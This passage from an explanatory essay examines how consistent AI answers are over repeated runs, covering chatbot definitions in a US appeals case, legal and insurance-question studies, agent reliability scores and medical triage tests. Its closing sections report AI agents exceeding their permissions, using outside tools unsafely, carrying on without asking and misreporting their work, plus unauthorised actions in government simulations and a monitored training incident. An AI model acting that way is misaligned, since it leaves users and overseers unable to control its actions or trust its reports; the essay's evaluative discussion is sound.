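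Newsom wrote separately about the phrase, which he had not found in any reputable dictionary. He asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning once and Claude twice. Claude's second answer was shorter than its first and gave fewer examples, which worried him, because a printed dictionary does not change between readings. He then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. A clerk also asked an OpenAI model once with the temperature set to zero, bringing the total to 34 answers.

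The answers differed in length, layout and examples, but Newsom found that they all shared a "common core" of restraint by bodily contact or by some object. He accepted the variation for two reasons. First, developers deliberately let chatbots vary their wording because most users want some variety. Second, if someone could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase meant, their answers would also differ in detail but share a core, which he takes to be the ordinary meaning. He therefore came to see slight variation as a point in the chatbots' favour.

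His appendix supports him on Deleon's robbery. None of the 30 answers gives pointing a gun as an example of physical restraint, and one expressly contrasts physical restraint with verbal commands. But some of the variation could matter in another case. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path, while none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's did. Rosenbaum cites two appeals courts that approved longer sentences for armed robbers who had blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. In a case like those, a judge who asked Claude only once might have missed the example that favoured the prosecution.

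Newsom also decided for himself which differences were minor, after forming a view of what the phrase meant. In a stricter test, people who knew nothing about the case would have read the answers and said what each definition implied.

### What ten matching answers prove

Suppose all ten of a chatbot's answers imply that a threat alone is not physical restraint. By the method in the first section, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any one answer would imply something different is about 26%. So even a chatbot that reached a different conclusion a quarter of the time could plausibly give ten matching answers in a row. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 matching answers. Pooling all 30 of Newsom's answers gives a bound of about 10%, but that bound applies only to the average for the three chatbots, and one of them could be much less consistent.

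A bound of 26% may be good enough for a judge who treats the chatbot as one more dictionary, but it is much too high if the answer decides whether someone spends longer in prison.

More repetitions would lower the bound, but they would still measure only consistency. Newsom wrote that if answers shared a common core, one could be more confident that the model was reaching the "correct" response. That is true of a system like B in the first section, whose errors vary from run to run, but not of one like A, which repeats them. While working on the first case, he had asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", and it described only a sled, although in the American South the word can also mean a woollen hat. If ChatGPT left out the hat every time, asking again would only make the incomplete definition look more reliable.

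Newsom was also reassured that the chatbots' answers matched the meaning Rosenbaum had put together from dictionary entries for "physically" and "restrained". The match would be stronger evidence if the chatbots had not learned from dictionaries. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, argue that language models probably draw more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, than on how people use them. Agreement between the three chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their developers probably trained them on much of the same text.

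### The same legal question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran a much larger test of repetition. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one and had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each to five paragraphs, with the names changed. Three paragraphs gave the facts and two gave the best arguments for each side. They asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at zero.

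| Model | Questions on which it chose each party at least once | Chance that two runs on a question agree | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 94–99% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 77–96% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 73–95% | 46% |

The ranges in the third column follow from the second. The low end applies if the model split ten to ten on every unstable question, and the high end if it split nineteen to one. The true figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably well above the minimum, because many of their unstable questions had only a few dissenting answers. If one answer in 20 differs, someone who looks at only ten of them will miss it half the time and mistake the question for a stable one. Even 20 runs will miss some instability, so the second column probably understates it.

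The last column shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Claude was by far the most consistent of the three, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. Its totals imply that on at least 180 of the 500 questions it chose the losing party all 20 times.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude matched the court slightly more often than chance and Gemini less often, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that margin is correct only if each model's 10,000 answers are independent, and its 20 answers to each question are mostly the same. With 500 separate questions, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the three results differs clearly from chance. A model that disagreed with the court was also not necessarily wrong, since one judge dissented in every case and the models saw only a summary.

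The study provides some evidence against Newsom's comparison with a survey of speakers. If a model's answers varied because the question was open to dispute, different models should give unstable answers to the same questions. All three models were unstable on 24 of the same questions, more than the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between them were weak (0.12 to 0.18). Most of the variation therefore came from the particular model. But these questions were about who should win a case, and answers about what words mean may vary differently.

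### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

At temperature zero, a program always picks the word with the highest calculated probability, so the same question should produce the same text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say nobody outside the companies can be sure why it doesn't, but they suggest several causes, including rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

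A language model performs a huge number of such sums, and a company may run the same question on different machines or divide the work differently when its servers are busy. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and therefore the rest of the answer.

Even if a model gave the same answer every time at temperature zero, that would not show how close the second choice was. A model that assigned Japan a 60% probability and Hong Kong 40%, as in the previous section's example, would answer Japan on every run. A judge who wants to know how uncertain a model is would learn more by repeating the question at the ordinary temperature setting.

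### Changing the wording

Newsom asked his question about restraint in the same words each time. Purushothama and colleagues tested what happens when the words change but the substance does not. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies and asked, in nine different forms, whether the policyholder was covered. In one form they asked "yes or no?" and in another "no or yes?". In some of the others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. In the rest, they offered two options in either order.

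Across 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios, a model reached the same conclusion under all nine forms of the question in only nine. Asking Llama-70B, a large model, whether it agreed that someone was "not covered" instead of "covered" changed by 44 percentage points the share of scenarios it judged to be covered. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under all nine forms in only five scenarios. In the other 133, an advocate who tried every form could have found one that supported whichever side they represented, and if they published only that one, the court would not know about the rest.

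GPT-4 was more stable than this makes it sound. In 125 of the 138 scenarios, at least seven of the nine forms produced the same conclusion. Some forms were also convoluted questions that people find hard too, such as whether one disagrees that a person is not covered. But across all the models, only a third of cases were unanimous even after the four most troublesome forms were dropped.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with about 30 people per scenario, which is close to the survey Newsom had in mind. GPT-4's probabilities accounted for at most 60% of the variation between scenarios in the share of people who said "covered". They predicted the majority's view in up to 83% of scenarios, but only with a cut-off chosen using the people's answers, and always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the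 bath cracks, and she claims under a policy for "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people said she was covered.

The results also suggest that people agree less than GPT-4's certainty implies. According to the researchers' fitted line, when GPT-4 puts all its probability on "not covered", about 30% of people still say "covered". A judge who repeated the question would get "not covered" every time and see no sign of that minority.

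Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong about one time in six is unfit for this purpose. But they also describe a study by Martínez, based on real disputes over meaning, in which GPT-4 sided with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions. Martínez concluded that models can track public consensus at least as well as the courts did. If judges misread ordinary usage as often as a chatbot does, its error rate is no reason to prefer their unaided impressions, though it may be a reason to survey people when a lot depends on a word's meaning.

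Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond the basic stages, and the companies have since replaced all the commercial models in these studies. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, described in the same paper, found that GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on was fairly robust to changes in wording but still did not track people's judgments well. If this holds for later models, repeating and rewording a question will reveal fewer problems, but the answers may still be wrong about ordinary usage.

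### How consistent human experts are

Lawyers and judges also disagree with one another. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, argues that comparing a model's answers with human lawyers' answers is of limited use, because each lawyer may answer differently. It would be unfair to reject a chatbot for inconsistency without asking how consistent lawyers and judges are.

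Fingerprint examination is one of the few professions with good evidence on how often people repeat their own decisions. In 2012 Bradford Ulery and colleagues reported a test in which 72 examiners each compared 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite.

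Claude was at least as consistent as the examiners, and GPT-4o and Gemini may have been, when consistency is measured by the chance that two runs agree. This comparison is fairer than counting the questions that got both answers, which was 43% of them for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had 20 chances to change its answer and the examiners had one. It is still rough, because the examiners had three possible answers and judges had disagreed on all the legal questions.

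The fingerprint study also shows that repetition detects some kinds of error better than others. The examiners had wrongly matched four of the pairs they saw again, and they repeated none of those errors. But they repeated 30% of the errors in which they had wrongly ruled out a match. A second look by the same examiner would therefore have cast doubt on all four false matches but left many of the missed matches undetected.

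People also regard a judge's inconsistency differently from a chatbot's. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed the judge from office. Either parent might have had a reasonable case, but people expect a judge to choose for a reason. A legal expert who reviewed contradictory answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A judge who asked once would have received a reasoned answer without knowing that the reasons depended partly on chance.

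### Whether panels and appeals would catch a chatbot's error

Courts have several ways of dealing with disagreement among judges. Three judges usually hear a federal appeal and publish their reasons, and a dissenter can explain why they think the others are wrong. Later panels must follow earlier ones, which makes decisions consistent but can preserve a mistake, as all three judges in Deleon's case believed it had. The full court can overrule the precedent. Rosenbaum called for this and pointed out that at least five other circuits read "physically restrained" more narrowly, while four read it broadly. Such a split can also persuade the Supreme Court to take a case.

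These procedures would catch some of a chatbot's errors. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, so they can correct a bad definition without knowing where the trial judge found it. Newsom's opinions also show how a panel limits the influence of one judge's research. The court decided both cases on other grounds, and neither of his colleagues joined his opinion about the 34 answers.

But an appeal court can examine a chatbot's role only if the judge discloses it. Newsom published his questions and the replies, whereas a judge who asks privately may leave nothing for the losing side to challenge. Even a disclosed test cannot always be repeated. Google had replaced Bard by the time Newsom's first opinion appeared. Many cases also never reach an appeal, including those of many sub-postmasters who pleaded guilty.

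Random variation in a chatbot's answers might eventually show up as conflicting decisions, as variation among judges does. A consistent error would be harder to detect. If judges in different circuits all got the same wrong definition from the same chatbot, their decisions would agree, and no circuit split would draw the Supreme Court's attention.

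## AI agents and medical triage tools tested over repeated runs

Judge Newsom could read all 34 chatbot answers before deciding whether to rely on any of them, but an AI agent that issues refunds or changes bookings may act before anyone reads its output. The people who deploy such an agent therefore need to know beforehand how much its behaviour varies. Researchers at Princeton have measured this for general-purpose agents, and two other teams have tested language models that judge how urgently patients need care. Developers can also act on such tests, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of a new model.

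### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and divided reliability into four dimensions. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench in which an agent serves airline customers.

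| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the result, the steps taken and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made software tools fail with a probability of 20% | Accuracy compared with normal conditions |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Whether its confidence matched its success |
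| Safety | Had a language model check the record of each task for broken rules | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious that was |

An earlier team had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. On the full set, agents looked less accurate and their confidence seemed less justified, because a faulty answer key marks a confident, correct agent as wrong. Testers who don't check their test for errors can therefore mistake its faults for failures of the system.

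Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), then subtracts the result from one. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, which would barely lower an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks gets the same score, so the measure has a similar weakness to the risk priority numbers in the first section. A company choosing between the two agents would have to look at the violations.

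### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from one, which gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

They call the average of this figure over all tasks "outcome consistency".

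| Successes in five runs | Score for the task | Chance that two runs agree at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 52% |

A single failure in five runs lowers the score from 1 to 0.36. This drop is less severe than it looks, because the score is twice the chance of agreement minus one, so zero means that two runs agree as often as two coin tosses. With only five runs, the score also tends to be slightly too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would have the same result four or five times by luck. System B from the first section, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, would average about 0.71, while system A would score 1.

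An earlier version of the paper misstated this calculation, and readers spotted the mistake, so scores quoted from that version may differ.

A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1 for consistency. This affects how to interpret the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. But a larger model can also score lower because it sometimes solves tasks that a small model always fails. Suppose a small model always solves 40 tasks in 100 and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. A larger model always solves the same 40, solves another 40 half the time, and always fails the last 20. Its accuracy is 60% instead of 40%, but its consistency over five runs averages only 0.68. A company might still prefer the small model if it can identify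 in advance the 60 tasks that model fails and give them to staff.

The other measures of consistency compare the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses across runs. Agents tended to use the same kinds of steps but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which could make a company's bills hard to predict.

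### What improved and what did not

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, including the newest.

Safety improved more clearly. Recent models broke τ-bench's rules less often, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models also handled tool failures and new data formats well, although the tests covered only a few of the changes an agent would face in real use. Reworded instructions caused more trouble. Some models handled them much better than others, and the latest models generally showed modest gains.

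The results for predictability are mixed. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, the tendency to report more confidence after successes than after failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. (Discrimination is the same statistic as the AUC of the sepsis alerts.) An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

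Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to combine the two properties into an overall score. They average the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and subtract the average from 1. The agent just described scores 0.79. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although its reports are just as useless for finding errors. The overall score therefore rises with accuracy, even though the paper presents its measures as independent of accuracy. The nearly flat trend on GAIA is more striking as a result, since better accuracy alone should have raised the overall score somewhat.

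Other features of the study may make progress look slower than it was. The researchers set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not allow this. Those models, which probably include most of the newest, therefore ran with their usual randomness. Even so, they were generally more reliable than the others. Results from the 26 τ-bench tasks are also imprecise. If scores for single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error on a model's consistency is about ±0.15, enough to hide a modest improvement.

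Rabanser and colleagues warn that their tests may overstate how consistent an agent will be in use. A company may need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy from an agent, which would probably make it less consistent. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each test, and the language model that judged safety makes mistakes. These limits are understandable, because running 191 tasks five times already takes 955 runs per model, before adding reworded tasks or tool failures.

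### Whether more capable models make separate tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept one objection to this work, that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but only at 100% accuracy, where there are no failures left to vary. Below that, outcomes can still vary between runs, within a limit set by the agent's accuracy. If its average success rate is a, its true outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

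The objection has some force, because a model that is right 99% of the time cannot be very inconsistent, whereas at 90% accuracy both system A and system B are possible. But an agent with 99% accuracy still fails 100 of every 10,000 requests, and its owner needs to know whether those failures share a cause. Rabanser and colleagues also expect developers to keep moving on to harder tasks, where accuracy starts low again.

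The newest models in the Princeton study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes two further OpenAI models and compares them with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Princeton results may therefore understate how reliable current agents are. But GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success and second on succeeding every time in the ranking in the first section, which suggests that a higher average success rate still doesn't guarantee more consistent success.

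Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real use. They don't specify the scores, but they say the requirements should be stricter for agents that act more independently. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, but a company probably can't tolerate that in an agent that issues refunds unattended. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, or use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early.

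Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Repeating the question would not have exposed the error if the chatbot gave every customer the same wrong answer.

### A triage tool run ten times

When a patient phones for medical advice, a triage nurse decides whether the patient needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. Under-triage delays care for sick people, and over-triage crowds emergency departments with people who could have waited. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this decision from call notes. The system selects one of 314 clinical guidelines, and a language model (GPT-5.2) answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then picks the most urgent level of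 care indicated by a yes answer.

The researchers compared this system with three simpler methods that use the same model. One gives the model the guideline and asks it to decide, another lets it search the web, and the third prompts it without either. Each method assessed the same 50 invented patients ten times, and the researchers scored the results on a five-level scale of urgency.

| Method | Average accuracy | Patients right on all ten runs | Right on some runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
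|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 97% | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Model with the guideline | 92% | 43 | 6 | 1 |
| Model with web search | 71% | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| Model alone | 66% | 28 | 10 | 12 |

The web-search version changed its answer for 13 of the 50 patients. These must be the same 13 for whom it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs for the nine patients it always got wrong. The counts also match for the other methods, so the model alone made the same mistake on every run for 12 patients.

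This limits what a clinic could gain by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Even if the vote were right for every patient on whom the answers varied, accuracy would reach only 76% for the model alone and 82% for the version with web search. In a typical run, the model alone got 17 patients wrong, including 12 it got wrong on every run. Giving it the guideline removed most of these errors.

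The model alone would score between 0.80 and 0.93 for consistency on the Princeton measure, and ALLMTS would score between 0.94 and 0.98. A clinic that looked only at consistency would see a fairly small difference between the model, which is wrong for a third of patients, and ALLMTS, which is wrong for about one in thirty.

The results for ALLMTS should be treated with caution. Its developers ran the test, and the publisher of the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test one question in a guideline. On two sets of cases from other researchers, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that those cases gave too little information to triage without asking the patient more, but real callers also leave things out. ALLMTS treats anything the notes do not mention as absent, so if a caller has chest pain and nobody writes it down, the system will probably underestimate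 the urgency on every run.

Janiszewski and colleagues also report that a panel of five nurses chose the correct level of care 94% of the time for the same 50 patients. They give only the panel's accuracy, so it is unclear whether a nurse who saw the same notes ten times would change her answer less often than the web-search version did.

### The same patient described differently

Patients with the same symptoms describe them in different ways. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang, Marzyeh Ghassemi (whose criticism of explanations appears above) and two colleagues tested whether this affects triage. After removing medical cases that contained gender-specific terms, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the rest by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more emotional or colloquial, or making the patient sound unsure.

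Five language models and ten physicians then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone became more emotional or colloquial, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than four points.

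A rewrite might accidentally change a medical detail, which could change the right answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewriting.

| | Overall | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
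|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians appear stable in this table partly because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians' majority opinion had not changed. The models' losses are more informative, because they show models changing their advice where doctors as a group did not. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger losses, since it should affect the original and rewritten cases about equally.

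Each model's answer was already the majority of three runs, so voting did not remove the sensitivity to wording. A clinic might do better to have staff record symptoms in neutral language before a model reads them, and then test whether that helps. It would also have to watch for unnecessary care, which the models recommended more often than the physicians did, and often more still after a rewrite. In the other triage study, most errors by the model alone were also over-triage.

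All five models are now old. GPT-4o also wrote the tone changes, which may not resemble how real patients write. A clinic choosing a current model would have to repeat the test with its own patients' messages.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and was designed to complete harder tasks with less human help.

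The tests examined whether GPT-6.1 Astra kept to the task and permissions the user had given it, and whether it described its work accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

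Inaccurate reports make it worse when an agent exceeds its permissions. The user may be able to undo the damage if the agent's report mentions it, but a user who relies on reports as a safeguard will miss it if the report leaves it out. In the failure table in the first section, this omission makes the same act harder to detect.

Jain also said that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that persistence can lead an agent to continue when it should stop and ask. A test that counted only completed tasks would have rewarded the agent for continuing.

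OpenAI has said little about the standard it applied. Jain said that the company sets an extremely high bar for models it releases to users. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. Comparison with a predecessor is a useful warning, but it is a weak standard by itself because a model can pass with any fault its predecessor had. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" in OpenAI's own rating of cybersecurity capability, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

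The press accounts do not identify the two evaluations or give the number of runs, the rate at which either model exceeded its scope, or the rate OpenAI would have accepted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the difference was large or came from a few bad runs. If the old model exceeded its scope on 2% of runs and the new one on 4%, OpenAI would need about 1,100 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could reasonably hold a model back on weaker evidence, because a delay does less harm than a serious failure across millions of users. But the public cannot check whether OpenAI would make the same choice again.

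In 10 of 122 trial runs by the AI Security Institute, or about 8%, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers had not authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a report by Live Science. A small number of runs can easily miss such behaviour. If every run carried an 8% risk, a tester who made ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no violation, and would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The institute thought that some of its tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

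OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training in September because of an incident involving a different model. According to InfoCity, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and has expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

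Those ratings describe what the model could do and the filters deal with what users ask of it, so neither shows how often it exceeds the scope of an ordinary task. Bloomberg and InfoCity report better results on several tests of professional work, but neither gives results for the scope and reporting tests that stopped GPT-6.1. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI corrected the behaviour or decided that new safeguards made up for it.

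### Making the argument before training

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

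For example, a developer might claim that an agent in training cannot seriously harm anyone outside the company. That claim could depend on the agent having no access to outside systems, and on staff noticing and stopping it if it gained access. The developer would then provide test results for each of these. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. A reviewer of the 737 MAX could have asked what evidence Boeing had that pilots would respond to a real sensor fault in three seconds.

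A safety case written before training cannot include tests of the finished model. Results from the previous model help, but developers cannot assume steady improvement, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. The case would have to rest mainly on the safeguards around the training, much as aviation regulators rely on the process developers follow when writing software.

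Developers can test those safeguards repeatedly in advance. Mint reports that in the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A reviewer of the next safety case could ask how much harm an agent might do in that time, and whether the company had practised stopping a run sooner.
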